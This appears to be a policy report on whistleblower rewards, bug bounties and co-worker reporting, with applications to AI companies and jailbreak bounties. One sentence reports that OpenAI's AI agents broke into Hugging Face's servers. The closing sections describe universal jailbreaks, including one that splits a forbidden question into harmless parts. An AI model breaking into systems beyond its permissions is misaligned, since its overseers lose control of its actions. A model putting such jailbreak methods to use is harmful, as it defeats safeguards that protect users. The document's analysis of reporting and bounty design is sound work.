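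Experiments on rewarding firms for reporting price-fixing have had mixed results. Schmolke and Utikal describe one in which the first firm to confess received the fines paid by the others. Participants formed many cartels under this rule, more than when confession brought only leniency. Some may have joined a cartel in order to report it. In a second experiment, where the same firms met repeatedly, rewards led to very high reporting rates and lower prices.

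### Whether money brings in lies

The main experiments on rewards give almost no evidence about how many false accusations a fund would receive, because participants could stay silent but could not lie. In the study by Butler and colleagues, a report had an effect only if the manager had broken the law. In the study by Schmolke and Utikal, a report revealed what the other person had chosen.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, tested legal protection in an experiment that let participants lie. Critics of this protection worry that employees who do poor work will invent accusations. When protection was easy to get, participants made more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence.

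In a review of whistleblowing research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) also conclude that protection from retaliation may encourage meritless claims. A company that offers job protection instead of cash would therefore still have to deal with false reports. The protection is most valuable to employees who expect to be fired, whether or not they have seen wrongdoing.

### Three court rulings

Real lawsuits give some evidence about weak claims. Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act can keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Appeals courts have interpreted the act differently, and each court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its region. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied three rulings that made these lawsuits more profitable:

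- In 1994, one court ruled that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the case. This gave whistleblowers more room to bargain.
- In 2002, another court allowed damages above the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007, a third court allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss.

The researchers compared the change in the affected courts with the change in other courts over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect the whole country. They had records of 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

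The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. A typical court received about three a year, so the increase was roughly one extra lawsuit every five years. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating each case. Dey and colleagues take this as a sign of better information, because the department can quickly drop a worthless claim. The share of cases that the department joined rose by 3.2% and the share that settled rose by 3% (both apparently percentage points).

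If larger rewards had mainly attracted frivolous claims, all three measures of quality should have fallen. They did not, which is good evidence against the strongest form of the criticism. The rise in settlements is less convincing than it looks, though, because the 1994 ruling made it easier for whistleblowers to settle and the threat of larger penalties gives companies a reason to settle even weak cases. The department may also have joined more cases to prevent the two sides from settling at the government's expense. The changes were smaller in lawsuits that the department started itself, so greater effort by the department probably does not explain the whole result.

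Most of the lawsuits still failed, with fewer than 30% ending in a settlement. In a draft titled *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) wrote that this raised the concern that such programmes attract many claims without merit. The draft is compatible with the final study, because a programme may receive many weak claims at any level of reward, while a larger reward attracts new claims that are no worse than the old ones.

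This finding may not apply to a fund that accepts tips by email, because inventing a tip takes almost no effort. A false lawsuit takes time and usually requires a lawyer, and a lawyer who is paid only after a win has good reason to refuse a hopeless case.

Dey and colleagues also tested whether larger rewards lead employees to bypass their companies. The share of employee lawsuits that followed an internal report did not fall after the rulings, and the estimates make a drop of more than 1.5 percentage points unlikely. But an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had no reason to sue, so the data exclude internal reports that worked. The whistleblowers who reported internally said their companies ignored 60% of the allegations, tried to cover up 10% and investigated 6%.

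Rewards probably also prevent some fraud. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) discusses a study by Leder-Luis that found the savings from a few large whistleblower cases exceeded the public costs of the entire programme. The post criticises the study for building comparison groups from different periods, which gives the researcher more freedom to choose, but accepts its conclusion because the estimated gains are so large compared with the costs.

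### What the reward was worth

According to the lawsuits, companies fired 37% of the employees who had first reported internally, and about 20% suffered no retaliation. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar people from the same companies and found that the whistleblowers' income was about $6,500 (8.6%) a year lower in the long run. The researchers could not see individual pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This method misses the losses of people whose pay fell but who did not move.

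They estimate the average reward at about $140,000, based on an 18.5% chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. That would cover more than 21 years of the estimated loss. But most whistleblowers receive nothing, and those who win receive about $760,000, on average four years after they sue. The cautious reporter from the earlier example, with $50,000 in savings and a 10% discount rate, would value this uncertain reward at about $28,000 today, enough to cover a little over four years of the loss.

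A similar percentage loss would cost an engineer who earns $400,000 about $34,000 a year. Even a guaranteed payment of the full $140,000 would cover only about four years of that loss. This suggests that protecting well-paid employees may do more than offering them a reward of ordinary size.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what motivates people to report wrongdoing, to help governments design an office that would receive tips about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports and filled in 58 data fields.

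At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers, or 87%, appeared to have a moral motive. Eight, or 27%, had a financial one, and at least ten seemed to hold a grudge. Many had more than one motive. 57% clearly suffered retaliation, and for another 10% the sources left open whether they did.

Only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them, so the low number for financial motives does not show that money is unimportant. The high number for moral motives is also hard to interpret, because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what colleagues who stayed silent stood to gain or lose.

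The larger problem is that the sample contains only successful whistleblowers. If 87% of the colleagues who stayed silent were also morally troubled by what they saw, moral motives would not explain why the whistleblowers spoke up. To test this, researchers would need a similar sample of silent witnesses, who seldom come to public attention. The sample also contains no false accusations, so it cannot show how often people make them.

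The fame of these cases also distorts the sample. Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because stories with a named whistleblower make better news. Dramatic retaliation may also have helped make some of the cases famous, in which case the sample would overstate the retaliation rate for whistleblowers in general. Even in a random sample, 8 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 46%.

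Beri and Baker make ten recommendations, and some depend much more on their data than others.

| Recommendation | Support from the 30 cases | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a share of the sanction; set sanctions high enough to remove the gain from breaking the law | Weak: 27% had a financial motive | Economic models, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record |
| Ban retaliation; offer witness protection after threats of violence | Strong: most suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats | Existing US law |
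| Accept anonymous tips; protect identities with good computer security | Little: only 13% sought anonymity | The argument that famous cases under-represent anonymous whistleblowers |
| Hire enough staff to process tips | None | Criticism that the SEC's office has too few people |
| Publicise the office; build trust in it | Some: at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on a report | Slow starts at the SEC and the CFTC |
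| Advise potential whistleblowers | Some: many seemed highly distressed | A study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom had stress-related health problems |

The recommendation to pay people is therefore based mostly on other research, including experiments like those by Butler and colleagues and by Schmolke and Utikal. So the 30 cases add little independent support for rewards, though they add more for protection.

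Beri and Baker also address the worry about false tips. Following Givati, they argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often those tips succeed. This argument is reasonable for a government office that can discard weak tips quickly, but less reassuring for an employer that has to investigate its own staff.

### Why British regulators refused

British regulators considered the same evidence and decided against rewards. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards asked for research into the American programmes. At the time, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority was "absolutely interested" in exploring cash incentives, according to Out-Law News' *MPs back stronger protections for UK whistleblowers*. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority then visited several US agencies and published their conclusions in *Financial Incentives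 for Whistleblowers* in July 2014.

They warned that rewards could attract opportunists who pass on rumours and damage innocent people's reputations. Some people might even draw others into insider dealing in order to report them. A defence lawyer could also argue that a paid witness had a reason to lie. This last problem is worst when payment depends on a conviction, as it does at Coinbase. An employer that pays once it has confirmed a tip from its own records gives the witness no financial stake in the trial.

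The regulators also objected to paying people for what was arguably already their duty, and to giving large sums to people who were already rich. They thought rewards from a regulator could undermine companies' internal reporting systems, and they pointed out that awards go to very few people and leave everyone else without help. More recently, Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people.

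The regulators' most disputed claim was that no empirical evidence showed rewards increasing the number or quality of reports. Butler and colleagues call this incorrect, citing research that Dyck, Morse and Zingales had published four years earlier. Employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in industries where the False Claims Act could reward them, compared with 14% elsewhere. But the regulators' conclusion was about financial services, and most suits under that act concern government spending such as health care. Fraud may also be easier for employees to notice in those industries. The regulators were right that the evidence for finance was thin in 2014, but too confident in concluding that rewards would not work.

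A rise in tips is poor evidence for or against paying whistleblowers. Butler and colleagues cite a 30% increase in tips to the SEC between 2012 and 2015, after it introduced rewards, but the Financial Conduct Authority's whistleblowing cases more than doubled between 2011 and 2013, when it offered none.

Later research weakens some of the regulators' objections more than others. Laboratory experiments show that people respond to rewards, and Dey and colleagues found no drop in internal reporting when rewards increased. Neither result bears on entrapment or the credibility of paid witnesses. Mechtenberg and colleagues showed in an experiment that stronger protection, the regulators' preferred alternative, also carries some risk of false reports.

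The British position had not changed by July 2018, when the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority replied to two American and European whistleblower groups that had criticised the 2014 note. In *Bank of England Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers Report*, Woods (2018) did not dispute their evidence but argued that the authority's whistleblowing rules aimed to make people feel safe to speak up, so critics should not judge them by the size of the resulting fines. By then, banks and insurers had to set up internal channels, tell staff about them and make a senior board member responsible for protecting whistleblowers.

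Woods's argument is stronger for early warnings than for reports of fraud. A warning that leads a bank to fix a problem in time produces no fine, so a regulator that counted fines would miss its greatest successes. According to the 2014 note, most British whistleblowing cases led to closer supervision and fewer than 1% to a financial penalty, so awards set as a percentage of the penalty would have paid for very few of them.

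### From fraud to AI dangers

Most of these studies concern broken rules, and the lawsuits also concern money that a court can recover. An engineer who believes a new model is dangerous may have evidence of neither, and a reward tied to charges or a fine would then pay nothing. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage than US financial regulators do, but that would not help in such a case.

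*Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* argues that the United States should reward reports of more environmental offences because environmental damage is hard to reverse. The same reasoning supports paying for warnings about irreversible harm from AI. But a reward paid out of a fine imposed after the harm is less useful the more irreversible the harm is. A government could instead pay a fixed sum when independent reviewers confirm that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, whether or not anyone was hurt.

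An AI danger may also be invisible to the public until it causes harm. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, the possibility of being judged by the public reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public did not know it was losing money, and raised it by about as much when the public did know. Employees may have expected an unaware public to see them as disloyal for reporting. This suggests that keeping a whistleblower's identity secret matters more for a warning about a model's hidden abilities than for a report of a visible accident.

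The findings apply better to tips about theft. Stealing model weights is clearly wrong, the employer is a victim, and the company can pay a fixed reward much like those in the laboratory. The main differences are that a co-worker is rarely certain of what they saw and knows the person they are accusing.

None of the studies measured whether rewards bring warnings sooner. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A delay of up to a year is short for a fraud that lasts three years, but far too long to stop a theft of model weights.

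A large company could test this on its own staff. It could ask trusted employees to act out 40 suspicious incidents, such as photographing a screen, in different offices, and announce a reward for reports in half of those offices beforehand. If co-workers reported 14 of the 20 incidents within a day in the offices with a reward and 6 of the 20 in the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The company could also count tips about people who were not acting to measure false alarms, which neither the experiments nor the lawsuits do.

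## What bug hunters, co-workers and AI employees say about reporting

A company could learn from a staged test how many co-workers report a suspicious incident, but not why the others stay silent. Researchers have used surveys and interviews to ask bug hunters, people who work alongside a possible insider threat, and AI company employees about reporting. Their answers do not always match their behavior.

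### What hunters want from a bounty

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their bounty work. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, had 159 hunters rate them, and interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons. Most of the 159 were men under 30, and 64 lived in South Asia and 22 in North America. Of the 115 who gave their yearly income from bounties, 90 earned less than about $30,000.

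The researchers turned the ratings into scores. The chance that a hunter prefers one factor to another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of the two. Among the benefits of bug hunting, money scored 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would prefer money to reputation about 80% of the time. Scores can be compared only within a row of this table.

| Subject | Highest-rated factors | Some low-rated factors |
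|---|---|---|
| Choosing a programme | Scope (0.156), expected reward (0.120), reward table (0.117) | Permission to publish (0.027), programme's age (0.023) |
| Benefits of bug hunting | Money (0.191), learning (0.170), enjoyment (0.140) | Reputation (0.048), merchandise and other non-cash rewards (0.013) |
| Challenges | Slow or missing replies (0.130), disappointing decisions on rewards or severity (0.120), unclear scope (0.082) | Legal threats (0.028), language difficulties (0.014) |

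Scope probably came first because it affects how much a hunter can expect to earn. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope, which gives them more places to look. Three focused on the rewards for low- and medium-severity bugs, mainly because they doubted they would find a critical one. A higher top reward would do little to attract them. This fits what happened after Google raised its rewards in 2024, when it got better bugs from a few people.

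The ratings also suggest that GitHub's merchandise is a poor substitute for cash. Five interviewees said they were content with merchandise, but the survey scores imply that a hunter would prefer money to non-cash rewards about 94% of the time.

Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment of a bug. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One described companies that fixed the bug, lowered its severity rating and then stopped answering. Two said they might not report a possible bug if they expected an argument about scope, and another said that exploiting bugs became more attractive when programmes were frustrating. These are only a few people, but a company that treats hunters badly may lose warnings without knowing it.

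Hunters also value a legal safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Only four of the first 56 hunters listed it among the benefits of bounties, but the other group of 159 hunters rated it fourth among the benefits. Six interviewees would not consider a programme without one.

Hunters rated reputation low, whereas earlier studies had inferred from hunters' behaviour that it might matter as much as money. Hunters may not like to admit they want recognition. They may also value reputation mainly for what it brings, since five interviewees said it helped them get invitations to private programmes, which would make it partly a way to earn more money.

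Akgul and colleagues recruited mostly active hunters, many of whom had published bug reports. People who had given up in frustration were less likely to take part, so the survey may understate the complaints. The first survey dates from 2019, before AI tools filled reviewers' queues, so slow replies are probably a bigger problem now.

### Reviewers and secrecy

Reviewers also complain about hunters. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) drew on two surveys, of 51 and 90 maintainers, and interviews with 17. The maintainers' greatest difficulties included pressure to review reports and hunters who cared more about money or CVEs than about improving security. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which a hunter can cite as a credential. The maintainer a hunter asks about payment may be an unpaid volunteer.

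Maintainers also rated private disclosure as one of the main benefits of bounties, but a bug can stay secret for longer than it takes to fix. Telang and Hydari argue in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs* (2025) that vendors' control over disclosure can delay patches and leave users unaware of risks. In an interview with Active Cyber (2024), Telang said that vendors can "buy silence" from hackers who would otherwise publish. He added that most hunters live overseas, where even a small payment is worthwhile.

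The hunters' ratings help to explain why they need little incentive to accept secrecy. They gave little weight to permission to publish when choosing a programme, but they rated access to others' published reports as the third most useful feature of a bounty platform. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees learned from such reports, and ten used them to judge programmes. A hunter loses little by signing a secrecy agreement, but if everyone signs, they all lose useful information. Private jailbreak bounties have the same drawback, which a developer could reduce by letting participants publish once it has fixed the problem.

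### Why co-workers keep quiet

US government employees with access to secrets have a duty to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, examined why they seldom do. For this study from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, they interviewed 45 managers at 20 agencies and held six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 co-workers. They asked the groups whether they knew of the duty, whether it was reasonable and what would encourage people to follow it.

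Participants accepted the duty to report and said they would report obvious dangers, such as security violations or violence at work. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble or mental illness, although the rules covered many personal problems. They often could not see how these related to espionage, and they feared that a colleague they reported would lose their job. One supervisor joked, "With Security, it's the death penalty!" Another had struggled to tell an investigator that an employee should not have access to secrets. Security staff dismissed the warning, and the employee had a breakdown soon after. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before reporting anyone again.

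More people say in surveys that they would report a co-worker than do so in practice. In one survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, four-fifths of the public said they would report a co-worker who broke security rules, but half of those would do so only if the co-worker ignored a request to stop. Asking first would give someone copying model weights time to finish or to destroy the evidence.

Co-workers interviewed during routine rechecks of people with security clearances gave relevant information in only 1% to 3% of cases. Most of the people under review had probably done nothing worrying, so this figure doesn't show how often co-workers report worrying behavior. A 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees is more useful because it covered both whether they had seen wrongdoing in the previous year and whether they had reported it. About half of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity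 said they had reported it, but the proportion varied widely.

| Wrongdoing | People who saw it | Share who said they reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Using an official position for personal benefit | 281 | 35% |
| Stealing government property | 140 | 37% |
| Stealing government money | 47 | 53% |
| Taking bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |

The rate for bribery comes from only 23 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 90%. Still, the results suggest that witnesses report more often when the offence is plainly serious. A company could therefore explain to staff what a thief could do with its model weights.

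MITRE's *Economic Espionage* measured whether employees actually reported a suspicious approach. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, a US research organisation, sent three LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. The messages appeared to come from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, and each went further than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported them. Some of the others may never have read the messages, so the rate among those who did could have been higher. The researchers then interviewed employees who had and had not reported the messages for an hour each, gave them a 109-item questionnaire, and found that the two groups had different attitudes.

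### Doubt, support and payment

Some witnesses notice many warning signs but assume an innocent explanation. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a US Navy spy, saw him copying from a sensitive communications line, noticed secret papers in his locker and knew that he took such material home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. A colleague of the naval analyst Jonathan Pollard did report him, after seeing him carry a package of top-secret material out of the building late on a Friday and get into a car with his wife. The report led to Pollard's arrest.

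Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended giving staff a short list of serious behaviours they must report. PERSEREC later produced one, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) says in *Personnel Security* that recognising the behaviours on it takes "little or no speculation". HSToday disagrees about some of them. The list includes removing secret material without authorisation, but a co-worker often can't know what a colleague has permission to do.

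AI companies would have the same problem, because an engineer who copies a large model file may be running an approved experiment. A company could let staff ask its security team whether an activity is allowed, without accusing anyone. If the activity turned out to be theft, the company could treat the question as a tip and pay for it.

A literature review that Wood and Marshall-Mies commissioned found that employees who trust management are more likely to report and to believe that someone will act on what they say. A later defence study, summarised by the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics (OPA), also suggested that a clear, trusted system and a supportive culture may increase reporting. The study drew on earlier research and expert interviews, so it does not show how large the effect would be.

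Among federal employees who saw waste or wrongdoing, the share who reported it rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992. Congress had strengthened whistleblower protection in 1989, and some agencies had begun encouraging staff to raise problems. Either change may have helped, but the surveys cannot separate their effects from those of other changes over those nine years. Protection was also incomplete, since two-fifths of those who had reported problems said in the 1992 survey that they had faced retaliation or threats of it.

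Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 16 financial services organisations about reporting co-workers, and called the existing research "sparse and unconvincing". Davison (2024) quotes their conclusion that employees want to report worrying behaviour, "but not at their own expense". None of these co-worker studies tested a cash reward. The best evidence on rewards is still Fiorin's experiment in Afghanistan, where payment could make people less willing to report absent colleagues.

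### What AI employees say

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' internal channels for raising concerns. One insider told its interviewers that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected subtle consequences for using them, rather than dismissal.

AIWI supports whistleblowers and campaigns for stronger protection, so it has a reason to emphasise such accounts. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to it. The interviews are good evidence that these worries exist, but they do not show what share of employees have them. AIWI has designed a survey of insiders on what stops them from speaking up. The survey includes trivial questions that only someone working in these organisations could answer, to keep out impostors.

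Employees have some reason to be distrustful. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. When AIWI asked AI companies in 2025 to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In the study it covers, 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. But "AI workers" can include many people outside the leading developers, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still write to a manager afterwards.

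In 2024, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes his case and argues for a stronger law than Congress has proposed.

AIWI examined six named whistleblowers and found that they had tried internal channels before going outside. Some change at the company followed in every case. Like Beri and Baker's sample, this one leaves out cases that never became public, but it suggests that a company often gets the first chance to act on a warning.

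### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, and two co-authors criticised the dismissals in October in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026). They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. They conclude that companies under voluntary rules will share only what suits them. According to their article, Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said she had accidentally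 opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI disputes this account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers deny going beyond their jobs. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

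Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the three researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. A company needs to enforce confidentiality, since an employee who leaks research could otherwise claim to be raising a safety concern. But the dismissals may discourage colleagues from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers said they feared the company's statements had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI could reduce that risk by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and whom to ask when they are unsure.

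### What a larger reward could change

Bug hunters have already decided to look for flaws, and many of their complaints are about whether and when they will be paid. In the reporter's inequality from the economic models, unfair grading lowers p, the chance of payment, and slow replies lower d, the value left after the delay. A company can raise both p and d without increasing the advertised reward.

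A co-worker's doubts are harder to overcome with money. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a colleague is stealing and would give up $10,000 to avoid putting an innocent friend under suspicion. Reporting then has an average cost of $9,500, so a reward paid only for a confirmed tip would have to exceed $190,000. If the company promised to check its logs without the colleague finding out, the co-worker might put the harm of a mistake at only $1,000, and a reward of just over $19,000 would be enough. The discreet check would encourage this co-worker to report as much as a tenfold increase in the reward would, without increasing what someone could gain by lying.

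Employees may also fear losing more than a reward is likely to cover. The Justice Department's largest early payment for fraud tips, $30,000, would have replaced about 1.5% of the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. OpenAI removed that risk by dropping its policy. The retaliation Beri and Baker found in most of their cases is harder to prevent. Some of it, such as a colleague's coldness or a missed promotion, would be difficult to prove under any whistleblower law.

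An offer of payment may even insult loyal co-workers. The supervisors in the PERSEREC focus groups often kept quiet about a troubled employee because they wanted to help. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said from prison that he wished someone had told a supervisor he was struggling. An employer would probably learn more about employees' drinking, debt or distress by offering confidential help than by paying informants.

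Small rewards for reporting recruiters' messages, suggested earlier, would avoid most of these problems, and MITRE's experiment suggests that many such approaches go unreported.

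## How insider tips, AI exploits and software flaws compare

Microsoft was paying for attack techniques, as well as reports of single flaws, eleven years before Anthropic announced rewards for universal jailbreaks. Microsoft's Mitigation Bypass Bounty opened in June 2013 and offered up to $100,000 for a new way around the defences built into Windows.

### Microsoft's bounty for techniques

These defences, called mitigations, make flaws harder to exploit but don't remove them. One stops the processor from running anything stored in memory meant for data. Another loads programs at unpredictable memory addresses, so attackers don't know which addresses to target.

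Microsoft's *New Bounty Program Details* (2013) gave the example of "JIT spraying", a technique Dionysus Blazakis described in 2010, as one that could have qualified. Browsers turn the scripts on web pages into machine instructions just before running them. In JIT spraying, an attacker writes a script whose instructions do something different if the processor starts reading them in the middle. The browser then fills large stretches of memory with the attacker's code and marks them as safe to run, which defeats both defences. Several software makers responded by changing how their products generate these instructions, which made many flaws harder to exploit, including some that nobody had found yet.

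Entrants had to send a white paper and a working attack on a real flaw. According to a later version of the rules, Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms*, the flaw could be one that the company had already patched, so someone with a good technique did not also have to find a new flaw. The technique had to:

- apply to at least one common class of memory flaw
- rarely fail
- need no unusual conditions
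- work on high-risk programs, such as browsers and document readers
- work on ordinary applications, as opposed to the core of the operating system
- work on the latest version of the product
- be new, meaning that Microsoft did not know of it and nobody had published it.

An entry could also use known methods, as long as the attack depended on the new one and the entrant explained which part was new.

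Microsoft judged novelty generously. In October 2013 it paid its first $100,000 bounty to James Forshaw of Context Information Security, although one of its own engineers had also found a variant of his technique. Katie Moussouris, then a security strategist at Microsoft, explained in *Congratulations to James Forshaw* (2013) that the company paid in full because the report was so good and outlined further variants. (She later reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5.) The second $100,000 bounty went to Yang Yu for three variants of known techniques. A spokesperson told Threatpost that Microsoft had still "learned something new" that would help it build better defences.

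In both cases Microsoft seems to have paid for what it learned, even if the technique was not entirely new. AI developers could judge universal jailbreaks the same way, since many will combine older tricks. But researchers can't count on a reward that isn't in the rules. To show what qualifies, developers could publish a jailbreak they have since blocked, as Microsoft did with JIT spraying.

In November 2013 Microsoft opened the bounty to people who had found attackers using a new technique. Microsoft's *Bounty Evolution* (2013) estimated that this increased the number of people who could submit from a handful of inventors to potentially thousands of incident responders and forensic experts. Participants had to register and sign an agreement before sending anything, and could earn up to $50,000 more for proposing a defence. Microsoft also hoped to hurt the black market. An exploit's price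 there depends partly on how long it will stay secret, so a buyer will pay less if the first victim's security team can sell the exploit to Microsoft.

By July 2017 Microsoft had listed three awards of $100,000 and one of $125,000 for bypasses, according to Bekker (2017). Three researchers from HP shared the largest, for defeating two memory protections in Internet Explorer (SecurityWeek). The four awards came to $425,000, more than a quarter of the $1.5 million Microsoft had paid in all its bounties. They averaged about one a year, so a long period without a winner may be normal for a bounty of this kind. Forshaw, Yu and the HP team all apparently worked out their techniques themselves, so their awards don't show whether the offer to incident responders worked.

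Microsoft later divided the reward into three levels. Under its 2018 terms, a fundamental advance that universally defeats current mitigations earned $50,000 to $100,000, depending on the quality of the report. A weakness in one mitigation's design earned $20,000 to $45,000, and a mistake in its implementation earned $5,000 to $15,000. The broadest warnings earned the most, unlike in 0DIN's price list for jailbreaks. A Microsoft bounty list with entries updated as late as February 2024 still showed this one as ongoing.

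The top technique reward is also large compared with Microsoft's current payouts. The company paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That averages about $7,900 per report.

### Google's bonus for new techniques

In its bounty program for attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, Google pays for techniques separately from flaws. *Roses are red, Violets are blue* (Vela, 2022) set a reward of $31,337 for the first working attack on a given flaw. Later attacks on the same flaw could earn $20,000 if they used a novel technique, and otherwise earned nothing. Every researcher who had entered so far had used the kernel's message queues to read protected memory. Google wanted more methods of this kind, which attackers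 could reuse in many different attacks.

In 2023 Google moved its kernel bounty to a new programme, kernelCTF. Google still offered a reward for novel techniques, at its discretion, and researchers could again demonstrate them on flaws that others had already exploited.

An AI developer could copy this separation. If two people used different methods to get the same forbidden answers from a model, the second person would earn the technique bonus, because the developer would learn of another weakness.

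### Flaws, techniques and tips side by side

| | Software flaw | AI exploit technique | Insider tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to check a claim | Reproduce it on a test system | Run it several times and grade the results | Compare it with records, then investigate |
| What counts as a duplicate | Another report of the same flaw | Hard to define, because techniques have many variants | A tip that repeats a rumour; an independent witness adds evidence |
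| Whether a fix exists | Usually, a patch | Often only a partial one, such as a filter or retraining | The company can cut off access but cannot recall what has leaked |
| When payment falls due | Usually once the company confirms the flaw | Once the technique passes the company's test | Often after charges, a conviction or a fine |
| What secrecy protects | Users, until they install the patch | Users and the public, with no clear end date | The tipster, the accused and the evidence |
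| Whom an error hurts | Reviewers, who lose time | Reviewers, and users if a needless filter blocks them | The person accused |

Machines can test both software flaws and jailbreaks, although one run may not be enough. In Google's kernelCTF, an attack earns a stability bonus if it works in 90% of runs. Google accepts attacks that work 70% of the time against one defence that relies on chance.

Nobody can verify a tip by rerunning it, so a fund needs to make the discreet check of records described earlier a separate stage, after reading a tip and before opening an investigation. The fund can also pay something at that stage, long before a court could reach a verdict.

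The difference in duplicates also matters, because a company that already knows about a flaw gains little from another report. In July 2017, Microsoft announced a wider Windows bounty that would pay up to 10% of the top reward for a flaw the company had already found (Srinivasan, Bialek and Miller, 2017). Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Announces Windows Bounty Program* interpreted this as a way to stop researchers from withholding reports of flaws that might not be new. If Anthropic used the same rate, it would pay up to $3,500 for a jailbreak it already knew about.

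A second independent tip about a person can be worth more than the first. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, the second tip raised the chance of guilt from about 2% to close to 50%. Paying only the first witness would discourage the second, but paying everyone would tempt people to repeat a friend's accusation. A fund should therefore pay later witnesses only for facts that earlier ones had not reported.

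Secrecy about software flaws may be losing some of its value. In December 2026, Rudra reported in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the Linux kernel project now publicly handles flaws found with AI, without an embargo. So many people are finding the same flaws with AI tools that keeping them secret mainly delays repairs.

This argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because publication helps attackers immediately but may not help anyone write a fix. Google can require researchers to publish a kernel attack before it pays them, since a patch already exists. It recommends that they publish the attack 30 days after the flaw becomes public, so that others have time to install the patch. A developer that doesn't know when it will be able to block a jailbreak cannot set such a date, but it could review each secrecy agreement every 90 days.

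### Paying for a problem with no fix

Suppose a jailbreak splits a forbidden question into a dozen harmless ones and has the model combine the answers. The developer can retrain the model to refuse the examples in the report, but the same technique may still work if someone splits the question differently. This may be one reason 0DIN found that eleven techniques it had already bought worked on Fable 5.

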